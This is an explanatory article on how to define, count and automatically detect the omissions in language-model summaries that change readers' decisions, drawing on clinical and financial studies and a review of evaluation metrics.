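# Measuring which omissions in machine summaries change readers' decisions

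## What is a consequential omission, and how does it differ from a hallucination?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a long text into a short one. For decades, most programs did this by extraction, which means picking sentences out of the original and joining them together. Large language models, which learn to produce new text from very large quantities of existing text, write new sentences instead. People now use them to condense hospital notes, company filings, scientific papers and recorded phone calls. The summary often goes to someone who has to make a decision and has no time to read the original document or record, called the source. Every sentence in such a summary can be true, and the summary can still mislead its reader because of what it leaves out.

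An omission is any information in the source that the summary does not convey. Every summary has omissions, because a summary is a reduction of the source, achieved by selecting or generalising what is important in it (Karen Sparck Jones, *Automatic summarising*, 1998). Readers want some of these omissions. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a study of calls about heart-attack patients, raters complained of missing laboratory tests and relevant history, but often praised the same set of summaries for filtering out talk that the receiving team did not need. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) write in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* that the right amount to leave out depends on the context, the input and the recipient.

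Only consequential omissions are faults. An omission is consequential if it leads a reader to a different decision from the one the same reader would make with the missing information.

### A penicillin allergy

Suppose a woman comes to a clinic with a sore throat and a fever. Her record is forty pages long, and a note from nine years ago records that penicillin gave her hives and made her throat swell. The clinic's software produces a summary that lists her age, her high blood pressure and the tablet she takes for it, five days of sore throat, and a positive test for streptococcus. Every statement matches the record, but the summary omits the reaction to penicillin. The doctor reads the summary and prescribes penicillin, a standard treatment. The doctor would have chosen another antibiotic if the summary had included the reaction.

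Someone who checked that summary against the record, sentence by sentence, would find nothing to correct. If the summary had contained the words "no known drug allergies", that would be a hallucination, a statement in the summary that the source does not support. Wael Salloum, a vendor of clinical AI, described cases of this exact error to the medical news site MDedge. The patient gets the same prescription either way, but a checker can find the hallucination because the false statement is in the summary.

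Leaving the allergy out of a summary affects only some of its readers' decisions. It makes no difference to an optician working out a lens prescription, or to a doctor who asks every patient about allergies before prescribing. The effect also depends on the format readers are used to. The two best-performing sets of instructions that Asgari and colleagues gave their model told it always to document whether the patient had drug allergies. A doctor used to such notes could reasonably take a missing entry to mean that the patient has none.

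### Why a hallucination is easier to call an error

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span of words that the input document does not support. Annotators marked these spans under strict instructions not to confuse this task with judging the summary's quality. A summary without hallucinations is faithful. In most of the literature, faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what is in the summary. It does not measure omissions, so even an empty summary would count as perfectly faithful.

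Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a paper on detecting omissions, that missing information leaves no span in the output to inspect. An annotator has to start from the source instead, much of which the summary rightly leaves out, so someone has to decide which omissions count.

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, call hallucinations "objective" and omissions "matters of judgment". In their example, a patient who complains of fatigue and dizziness also mentions a trip to the mountains of Vermont. The trip is probably irrelevant, but it may be critical if the doctor suspects Lyme disease. Similarly, a patient's love of iceberg lettuce is unimportant unless someone suspects a Listeria infection.

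Clinical studies often define an omission partly by whether the missing information matters. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as fabricated information that is not in the doctor's original note, and an omission as information from the note that "the reviewer deemed relevant" but the summary lacks. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts missing information as an omission only if it is necessary for safe and effective care. Asgari and colleagues count only clinically relevant omissions, and label one "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Omission counts in these studies therefore include only omissions that someone thought mattered. The "major" label comes closest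 to a consequential omission, but it records a clinician's prediction about a decision, and the study did not observe doctors making decisions.

Judging a hallucination also takes some discretion, so the contrast with omissions can be overstated. In the study of heart-attack calls, a model inferred a brain complication of liver disease from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis. Raters marked this plausible inference as a hallucination because no one on the call had named the condition. Maynez and colleagues describe a model that added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about a London mayoral election. The year was correct but did not appear in the article. They found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate such additions.

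Reviewers don't necessarily disagree more about omissions than about hallucinations. In the emergency-department study, pairs of reviewers agreed on omissions 91.9% of the time before any discussion, compared with 93.6% for hallucinations. Some of that agreement is to be expected, since most sections of most summaries had neither error. The reviewers were also all emergency-medicine residents following one protocol, so they shared an idea of what the summary was for. A cardiologist or an insurer might have listed different omissions. Sparck Jones argued in 1998 that the general-purpose summary is an illusion, and that no one can evaluate summaries properly "without knowing what they are for". A reviewer needs to know what mattered, to whom, and for which decision before calling an omission an error.

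### Facts and coverage

Researchers usually count omissions by splitting the source into atomic facts, short single claims that a person or program can check one at a time. "She has had severe pain in her left knee since Tuesday" might yield three: she has pain in her left knee, the pain is severe, and it began on Tuesday. Coverage, also called completeness, is the share of the source's facts, or of its important facts, that the summary conveys. Measuring it means checking the source's facts against the summary, whereas measuring faithfulness means checking the summary's claims against the source.

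*OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital stays, judges salience and coverage separately. Salience is how likely a clinician would be to include a source sentence's content in the summary. Coverage is whether that content is absent from the summary, indirectly reflected or directly stated. The system flags sentences that rank high on salience and that the summary does not cover. Karkehabadi and colleagues address only coverage. Their method starts from a fact that someone has already designated, and they treat the choice of fact as outside its scope.

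Even a good measure of salience does not measure consequence. Most clinicians would include a patient's blood-pressure tablet in a summary, although leaving it out may not change how a sore throat is treated. Few would mention Vermont, which could affect the treatment.

### Three kinds of omission

The simplest kind of consequential omission is a whole missing fact, such as the penicillin allergy. In Schumacher and colleagues' consultation, the summary by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, described the patient's fatigue and dizziness at some length but left out her low haemoglobin, the obvious clue to the cause of both. Williams and colleagues report a summary that didn't mention that staff had activated a "code stroke", the hospital's emergency response to a suspected stroke. The physician who scored the errors for potential harm gave this one a 4 on a scale from 0 to 7, meaning it could cause permanent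 harm.

Sometimes a summary keeps a fact but drops a qualifier, as when "severe pain" becomes "pain". Schumacher and colleagues count this as an omission of the fact. They concede that the rule is strict, since it also applied to a summary that mentioned a patient's attempt at a low-salt diet without naming the foods she was avoiding. Whether a lost qualifier is a separate kind of omission depends on how finely one divides the source. If "the pain is severe" is an atomic fact, then the summary has omitted a whole fact. The distinction is still useful because a doctor who reads "pain" has less reason to ask about it than one who finds no mention of pain.

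In the remaining kind of omission, the summary keeps a headline claim but drops the caveat that told the reader how to interpret it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) uses a made-up news item in which TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion when analysts had expected $2.3 billion. In the paper's hallucinated summary, TechCorp beats expectations. A summary that stopped after the revenue figure would contain nothing false, but an investor could not tell from it whether the quarter was good or bad.

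*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from a Lockheed Martin earnings call, the conference call on which managers discuss results with investors. Management described the "Golden Dome" opportunity as fluid and not yet possible to quantify, and warned that, despite charges already taken on older programmes, it could not rule out further problems. One model's summary included the line "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" but omitted both caveats, while a second model's summary kept them. A model reader, a language model that makes the decision in place of a person, was neutral on the shares when given either the full call or the second summary, but bullish when given the first.

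### Where omission shades into hallucination

Shortening "severe pain" to "pain" is purely an omission, because a patient with severe pain does have pain. Dropping "may" from "the drug may reduce the risk" makes the claim stronger than the one in the source. Dropping words that limit a claim to certain people, doses or periods has the same effect. A workable test is to read the summary's sentence alone and ask whether the source supports it. If it does not, the omission has produced a hallucination. Swapping one qualifier for another also fails this test. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that used "severe" for a patient's narrowed heart valve where the notes had "moderate", and rightly classifies this as a hallucination.

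Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give a clear example of a summary that overclaims by leaving out details. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had concluded that two weekly doses beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body-mass index. In a summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar in such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the body-mass result, leaving a general claim about the drug. Peters and Chin-Yee call such overgeneralisation a subtle form of "hallucination". They define overgeneralisation broadly enough to include a change from past to present tense, which many editors would accept, and they grant that broad claims are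 sometimes warranted. They compared summaries with the source's wording and did not ask whether the evidence justified going further.

Other papers draw the line differently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the source contradicts or does not support, and lists "Omission of Qualifiers" among its ten types. This type fits the definition because it covers dropped hedges that turn tentative claims into definite ones. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* goes further and makes "clinically consequential omission" itself a type of hallucination. By that definition, the penicillin summary is hallucinated, even though no word in it can be identified as the error. The review's reason, that a missing contraindication may harm a patient as much as an invented one, is reasonable. But calling both hallucinations obscures a practical difference,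 since an editor can delete an invented claim, while repairing an omission requires adding text and, where the length is fixed, cutting something else.

A summary can mislead even when all its text is copied from the source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine summaries made entirely of text from news articles. One, about Mount Everest, placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Omitting the words between these two fragments created a false claim, since the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. Two annotators objected to the impression another summary gave, because they thought readers would credit football players and wrestlers with winning a steak-eating contest. Zhang and colleagues broadened the definition of unfaithfulness to include such cases, while noting that the literature usually limits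 it to statements that do not follow from the source.

The Lockheed Martin summary is also a borderline case. Its phrase "the main new upside" arguably overstates what management said about Golden Dome, and it clearly omits the warning about older programmes. We can't tell from this example which of the two influenced the model reader.

### Judging the text and judging the decision

All the checks described so far, apart from the model reader's verdict on the shares, look at the text. Researchers call that intrinsic evaluation: judging a summary by its content and wording, usually against the source or against a summary that a person wrote. Extrinsic evaluation judges it by how well people or programs do a task with it. (Maynez and colleagues also speak of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, meaning those that distort material from the source and those that bring in material from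 outside it. The two pairs of terms are unrelated.)

Sparck Jones sketched an extrinsic test of summaries long before language models could write usable ones. In her example, public librarians use summaries of book reviews to decide what to buy. Checking whether each summary contains the bibliographic details it should is easy but establishes little. She thought only recording the librarians' purchases, and checking whether decisions made from the summaries match those made from the full reviews, would properly establish the summaries' quality. She warned that this would take careful sampling and perhaps quite a large study.

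A decision flip occurs when a summary leads to a different decision than the source would have. Lee and colleagues apply this idea to investment judgements, rating a summary by how well it preserves the decision the source would have produced. This standard does not consider whether the source is right. If an unfair review would have led the librarian to reject a good book, a summary that leads the librarian to buy it has still flipped the decision.

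A flip is evidence of a consequential omission, but not proof. A hallucination or a change of emphasis can cause a flip, and a reader might decide differently on a second reading of the same document. An omission can also be consequential without causing a flip. Suppose a summary of a company report drops both a profit warning and a large new contract, and an investor holds her shares, as she would have after reading the full report. She would sell if the summary restored only the warning, and buy if it restored only the contract.

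## How often do machine summaries leave out something important?

Published omission rates range from about 3% to almost 50%. Three counts of omissions in medical text written by 2023 versions of GPT-4 show where much of that variation comes from.

Asgari and colleagues, all employees of the medical AI company Tortus AI, checked 450 notes of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The notes left out relevant content from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) had no support in the transcript.

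In summaries of 100 emergency visits, Williams and colleagues found at least one relevant omission in 47% and at least one hallucination in 42%.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl and colleagues asked 10 physicians to try a tool that summarises patients' charts. The physicians wrote free-text comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and counted 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinated or wrong information. The physicians did not have to search the charts for missing information, so the 46 complaints may not include every omission.

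### Changing the unit

The 3.45% is a share of all the sentences spoken in the consultation, many of which don't belong in a note. An average transcript had 110 sentences, which makes 3.8 omissions per note. In their comments, Williams and colleagues' reviewers listed 64 omissions in 100 summaries, or 0.64 per summary. The study with the lower percentage therefore found about six times as many omissions per document as the study with the higher one.

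| Source | Omissions, as published | Hallucinations, as published | Omissions per document | Hallucinations per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.8 | 0.42 |
| Williams and colleagues | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Kahl and colleagues | 46 comments | 5 comments | 0.31 | 0.03 |

For hallucinations, a gap of nearly thirtyfold between the first two studies almost disappears.

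The unit also affects how omissions compare with hallucinations within one study. Asgari and colleagues reported omissions as a percentage of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a percentage of note sentences. The omission percentage was a little over twice the hallucination percentage, but omissions were nine times as common per note, because a transcript has far more sentences than a note. The doctors rated 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions as "major", or liable to change the patient's care, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

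Those 286 omissions were concentrated in certain experiments, so the share of notes containing at least one was probably below 47%. That is roughly the share expected if the omissions had been spread randomly across the 450 notes, and it happens to match Williams and colleagues' figure.

### Length, model and instructions

A summary of a longer source can leave out more. The emergency notes had a median length of about 800 words, and GPT-4 cut them to 235. The hospital records behind *OmitEHR* are much longer, averaging nearly 600 sentences per stay. In 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than GPT-4, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. That figure depends partly on the program that searched for omissions, because the clinicians judged only the ten most likely ones it proposed for each summary. When a different program proposed the ten, they confirmed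 an average of 3.3.

A longer summary is not necessarily more complete. Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, an older model. Its summaries were more than 50% longer than GPT-4's, but half of them still had omissions. The two models differed more in hallucinations, which appeared in 64% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 42% of GPT-4's.

Some omissions happen because the model never receives the full text. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and output combined, and 27 comments concerned that limit. One physician complained that it had restricted the summary to two notes. Later models accept far more text, so this cause should matter less now.

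Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Asgari and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 throughout and mainly changed its instructions. In one series of experiments, they added a style guide and rules about headings, and major omissions fell from 61 to none in 25 notes. When they had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing, the batch had 47 major omissions, compared with 24 in a batch without that step. The overall rate of 3.45% is an average over good and bad sets of instructions, so it does not describe any one product.

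### The reviewer's standard

A test of AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a recorded consultation, provides the most direct evidence on how much the reviewer matters. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. A language model searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to check. The researchers then used two models from different companies to challenge each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 errors remained. By this standard, 31% of the notes had at least one error of any kind and 15% had an omission.

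Fox and colleagues then took 115 of the notes and changed only the instructions to the reviewing model. The model flagged 28% of the notes when told to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to, and 97% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

Neither figure is the true rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 proposed errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. This suggests that the strict count is too low, although the clinicians accepted nearly everything they saw.

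Only 6% of the proposed omissions met the strict standard, compared with 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check against the text. A model that re-read 40 of the rejected omissions attributed 26 of the rejections to a judgement that the fact was immaterial or did not belong in that kind of note. In another 10 cases, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

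When human reviewers audited AI-written notes in earlier studies, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox and colleagues found 23%, and argue that differences in method could explain the gap. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the share of omissions stayed between 22% and 34% under every reviewing standard they tried. The initial search may have mattered more, since only one of its eleven targeted passes looked for omissions, but they did not measure how that affected the count.

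Reviewers have less to disagree about when a form specifies what a record must contain. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used both video and sound recorded 2,160 items from simulated medication histories. It omitted 10 and got 36 wrong.

### What tends to go missing

In the emergency summaries, the most frequent omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination (13 of the 64), followed by scans, symptoms, and treatment or specialist advice given in the department. Two summaries did not mention allergies.

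Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, examined the 20 least complete of 292 summaries written by GPT-4o at a Dutch hospital. Ten lacked part of the clinical course (what happened to the patient during the stay) and nine lacked part of the plan for further care, both of which a doctor taking over the patient needs.

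Some omissions are specific to one product. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient but kept the advice that followed from it. It did so in both its note formats, which suggests that the product's design is the cause.

Machine summaries of science most often leave out the wording that limits a finding to the people studied. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary of each, 31 of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one, as did 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by LLaMA 3.3 70B. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly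 doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Because a change of tense alone counts, these figures overstate how often a summary lost a caveat that would matter to a reader.

The medical rates are not a reliable guide to other fields. Contracts and meeting minutes differ from medical texts in length, structure and readers, and each of these affects the count of important omissions.

### Comparison with summaries written by people

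Doctors also leave facts out of their notes, and estimates of how many vary as widely as they do for machines. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 53 clinician-written notes from the collection of mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues used, and counted 574 missing facts, nearly 11 per note. An earlier study that Asgari and colleagues cite put the figure for human-written notes at four.

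Comparing a machine's rate from one study with a human rate from another is therefore unreliable. Asgari and colleagues make such a comparison when they conclude that their best instructions brought errors below human levels. When they had clinicians write notes and checked them the same way as GPT-4's, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

Some head-to-head comparisons have favored machine summaries, and others have favored human ones. At the Dutch hospital, raters who did not know who had written each summary gave GPT-4o a median of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians a median of 5. The physicians' summaries were also longer, averaging 204 words to GPT-4o's 124. The raters did not have the full patient record, so they could miss a fact that neither summary mentioned.

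Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 and family doctors summarise patients' histories from simulated records, in about 100 words each. Raters, who were given the full records, thought GPT-4 less likely to omit important information. But they agreed that its summaries contained nothing superfluous in only 41% of ratings, compared with 92% for the doctors' summaries. Overall, they slightly preferred the doctors' summaries.

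GPT-4o also scored higher than physicians on completeness, 3.69 against 3.25 out of 5, in Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*. Each summary was a single sentence about a patient arriving at an emergency department. The setup favoured the model, because raters judged both sentences against a packet of earlier hospital notes that the model had drawn on. The physician had written theirs as the opening line of that day's note, not as a summary of the packet.

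Two other comparisons also disagree. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an AI scribe's notes scored 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness and freedom from omissions, and clinicians' notes scored 3.94, but the study compared only 18 pairs of notes. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored slightly higher than the model's for completeness, 4.16 to 4.00. These comparisons are not a good basis for saying that either doctors or machines generally omit more.

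### Importance as a prediction

All these counts depend on judgements of importance, which are unstable. Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance. In a second test, a different pair of models using written grading rules agreed much more. Shared rules make a count easier to repeat, but they can't show that the facts graded as critical are the ones that change decisions.

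An omission can be relevant without being dangerous. The omissions in the emergency summaries averaged only 0.67 on the 0-to-7 scale of potential harm. Many studies don't assess harm at all. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation in which only one had analysed the risk to patients.

A harm score, like the "major" label, is only a prediction. One of the 64 omissions in the emergency summaries was a positive urine test for cocaine, which the reviewer called "not extremely relevant". But the result might be very relevant to a doctor who sees the patient a month later with chest pain. To find out, someone would have to give that doctor the summary with and without the test result and compare the decisions.

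## What do the usual summary metrics measure, and what can they not see?

Having doctors compare summaries with records is slow, so developers usually score summaries with automatic metrics. Most of these metrics compare the summary with another text and return a number. Whether a metric detects an omission depends largely on the direction of that comparison. Precision is the share of the summary's content that the other text supports or contains. Recall is the share of the other text's content that appears in the summary. A missing fact lowers recall, but the precision calculation doesn't include missing facts.

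### Comparison with a reference summary

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a set of measures that compare a machine's summary with "ideal" summaries written by people, known as references. ROUGE-1 counts matching words and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The basic recall formula is:

ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all N-word sequences in the reference)

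ROUGE can penalize an omission if the reference contains the missing fact, but the penalty depends on how many words the fact takes up. Suppose the reference includes the sentence "She has an allergy to penicillin". A summary that leaves this out loses up to six matching words. A summary that says "She has no allergy to penicillin" loses only one, so it scores better than the one that omits the sentence, although either could lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin.

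BERTScore compares words by similarity of meaning instead of requiring exact matches. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word in its context, produced by a language model. In *BERTScore* (2019), Zhang, Kishore and colleagues give the example of "people like foreign cars". Two older metrics wrongly rated "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to it than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the sentence about travel shared more words with it.

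BERTScore calculates recall by pairing each word in the reference with the most similar word in the summary and averaging the similarities. Precision pairs each word in the summary with the most similar word in the reference, and the usual score combines the two. An omission lowers recall only partly, because each word of the missing fact is still paired with its nearest match and that similarity counts toward the average. Even randomly paired sentences score above zero, and Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled score that corrects for this.

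BERTScore can also give more weight to rare words. A word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a word found in all of them has a weight of about zero. In a clinic where every reference is a single line that mentions allergies, the word "allergies" would hardly count, while the trip to Vermont would count for a lot whether or not anyone suspected Lyme disease.

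Both metrics depend on the reference. If the reference leaves out the allergy, a machine summary that also leaves it out does not score lower for the omission. The clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues studied are incomplete references of this kind. They graded 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies between those notes and the transcripts as critical. In medical summaries, Schumacher and colleagues found almost no correlation between ROUGE and a count of omissions weighted by importance.

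### Checks against the source

Other metrics compare the summary with the source, without using a reference summary. They measure faithfulness, and most start from the statements in the summary.

Entailment checks use a model that estimates the probability that one passage supports another. In *SummaC* (2021), Laban, Schnabel and colleagues split both texts into sentences and use such a model to score each summary sentence against every source sentence. The simpler of their two methods keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. In their example, a three-sentence summary has best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Deleting the unsupported third sentence raises the average to 0.985, as it should. Also deleting the first sentence, which is true, would raise it again to 0.99.

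The fourth source sentence in this example supports nothing in the summary, so removing it would not change the score. Their second method replaces the maximum with a formula learned from examples, but it still produces one score per summary sentence and averages them. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes a similar procedure for AlignScore, which cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, finds the chunk that best supports each summary sentence, and averages the results. Both metrics score only the sentences that appear in the summary, so neither can detect an omission as such.

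QAFactEval turns the summary into a quiz. In *QAFactEval* (2021), Fabbri, Wu and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Pick out phrases in the summary to serve as answers.
2. Generate a question for each answer.
3. Have a model answer the questions from the source.
4. Score how closely the two sets of answers match.

In a toy example, the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The program generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", which exposes the error. It generates no question about the excited fans, whom the summary also omits.

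Fabbri and colleagues deliberately excluded omissions. One of their test collections had labelled omissions as errors, and they relabelled those summaries as factually consistent. *QuestEval* (2021) also generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, so a question with no answer can reveal an omission. Fabbri and colleagues left out these questions because including them could mix up consistency with relevance, which is a reasonable choice for a measure of faithfulness.

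FActScore splits a text into atomic facts and checks each against a trusted source:

FActScore = (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the text)

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the percentage of facts in machine-written biographies that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, a search-based system, scored 71%. Every fact has equal weight, and the score leaves out biographies that a model declined to write. Min and colleagues state that the metric measures precision and not recall, so a model that writes fewer facts may score higher. They also found more errors towards the end of the biographies, so a model could improve its score by stopping early.

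### Language models as judges

A more flexible approach is to give a language model the source and ask it to judge the summary. G-Eval, a widely used version, has the model score several named qualities, such as coherence and relevance. Unlike an entailment check, a model judge can look for omissions if instructed to, but evidence from 2026 suggests that asking it an open question about completeness gets poor results.

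Fox and colleagues tested judges on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note omitted a fact from the consultation, although traces of it sometimes remained elsewhere in the note. In another 202, the flawed note had an added or altered fact. They tried eight versions of a judge, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the answer was a verdict or a score, and whether they asked once or eight times. Guessing would rank the flawed note below the clean one half the time. Counting ties as half, the eight versions ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions. The figures for G-Eval were 89% and 57%.

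These figures overstate how well the judges would do in a clinic, where there is no complete copy of the note to compare against. When the judges saw one note at a time, the best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The versions that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of them, but also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

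Changing a judge's instructions helped only slightly. One judge that Fox and colleagues use in production had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors" and ranked 52% of the omission pairs correctly. It ranked about 51% correctly with that line deleted, and 56% when the line was replaced with an instruction to report omissions.

All these judges had to answer briefly and without reasoning first, which may explain part of the result. Two of the designs did better with a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be turned off. One of these two designs flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 4% of clean notes. Even so, the Gemini judges correctly ranked 55% and 68% of the omission pairs, compared with at least 95% of the pairs with added or altered facts.

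DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar weakness in judges of chatbot answers to patients' questions. They defined an answer as incomplete if an omission could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care. The judges' AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

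Adding worked examples to the instructions made the judges flag more answers but no better at identifying the incomplete ones. When a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was the lack of advice about avoiding weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was the lack of warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A study that compared only the verdicts would have counted this case as agreement.

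Part of this disagreement may come from the labels used to score the judges. For one of the two datasets, DeLucia and colleagues derived those labels by having GPT-4.1 apply clinicians' criteria, so the labels contain some error. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini, and a medical model the same size as Llama, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

Outside medicine, Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they conveyed one chosen fact. They compared their own method with eight existing ones. The best of the eight, an entailment check on that fact, had an AUC of 0.64, and the others scored between 0.50 and 0.62. This is weaker evidence about judges because several of the methods were simplified versions run on small models.

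### Counting the expected facts

Coverage scores missing content directly. Suppose the record of the woman with the sore throat contains ten atomic facts:

1. She has had a sore throat for five days.
2. She has a fever.
3. Her test for streptococcus was positive.
4. Penicillin once gave her hives and made her throat swell.
5. She has high blood pressure.
6. She takes a tablet for it.
7. She is 54.
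8. She had a flu vaccination in October.
9. She works in a library.
10. She wears reading glasses.

Suppose a patient's record contains ten facts, and a summary states four of them, including a reaction to penicillin. Its support score is 4/4 because all its statements are true, and its coverage is 4/10. A second summary replaces the penicillin reaction with another fact from the record, a flu vaccination, and both scores stay the same. A doctor who reads the first summary chooses another antibiotic, but one who reads the second prescribes penicillin.

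Weighting the facts can fix this case. In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people write reference summaries of the same source. Each fact's weight is the number of references that contain it. A summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for that number of facts.

Suppose four doctors each write a reference summary. All four include the first four facts, but only one includes the flu vaccination. The summary with the penicillin reaction scores 16/16. Replacing the reaction with the vaccination lowers the score to 13/16, so the Pyramid score does reflect the omission.

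But replacing the fever with the vaccination also gives 13/16, and a doctor who knows about the sore throat and the positive test would probably prescribe the same drug without knowing about the fever. The weights measure how many writers included a fact. If only one of them had mentioned the penicillin reaction, leaving it out would have lowered the score no more than leaving out the vaccination. More references make the weights more stable but don't change what they measure.

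In *FineSurE* (2024), Song, Su and colleagues use a list of key facts, short statements that a good summary should convey. A language model matches each key fact with the summary sentences that support it:

Completeness = (key facts that the summary conveys) ÷ (all key facts)

A separate conciseness score is the share of summary sentences that match at least one key fact. It penalises summaries that score high on completeness by including everything.

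Song and colleagues think people are best placed to write the list, because they understand the priorities of their field. Where no list exists, a language model can write one. Either way, completeness measures how much of the expected content a summary includes. If the list has five facts, including the penicillin reaction and the blood-pressure tablet, omitting either one lowers the score by 20 percentage points. The formula also contains nothing about the reader, so a summary gets the same score whether it goes to an optician or a prescribing doctor.

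Newer metrics make the list more specific to the task. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes a method that extracts statements from a collection of documents, keeps those relevant to the user's question, and then looks for gaps. It can identify the missing statements, which a single score cannot do. But relevance is still a judgement about the content, and the method does not test whether a missing statement would change what the user does.

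FineSurE measures expected content fairly well. Song and colleagues compared several metrics with human completeness scores for news summaries by 25 systems. The table gives the correlation across individual summaries and the correlation between the rankings of the systems.

| Metric | Individual summaries | Ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| BERTScore | 0.455 | 0.619 |
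| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.314 | 0.908 |
| FineSurE, key facts by GPT-4 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| FineSurE, key facts by people | 0.688 | 0.949 |

The comparison favours FineSurE in two ways. The human scores came from the same key facts that FineSurE used in its best result, and the G-Eval figures are for coherence, since standard G-Eval has no completeness score. Song and colleagues report that FineSurE still did better when they adapted G-Eval's instructions. The gap between G-Eval's two figures matters more here, because it shows that a metric can rank 25 systems almost as people do and still be a poor guide to whether a particular summary is complete.

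### Do higher scores mean more useful summaries?

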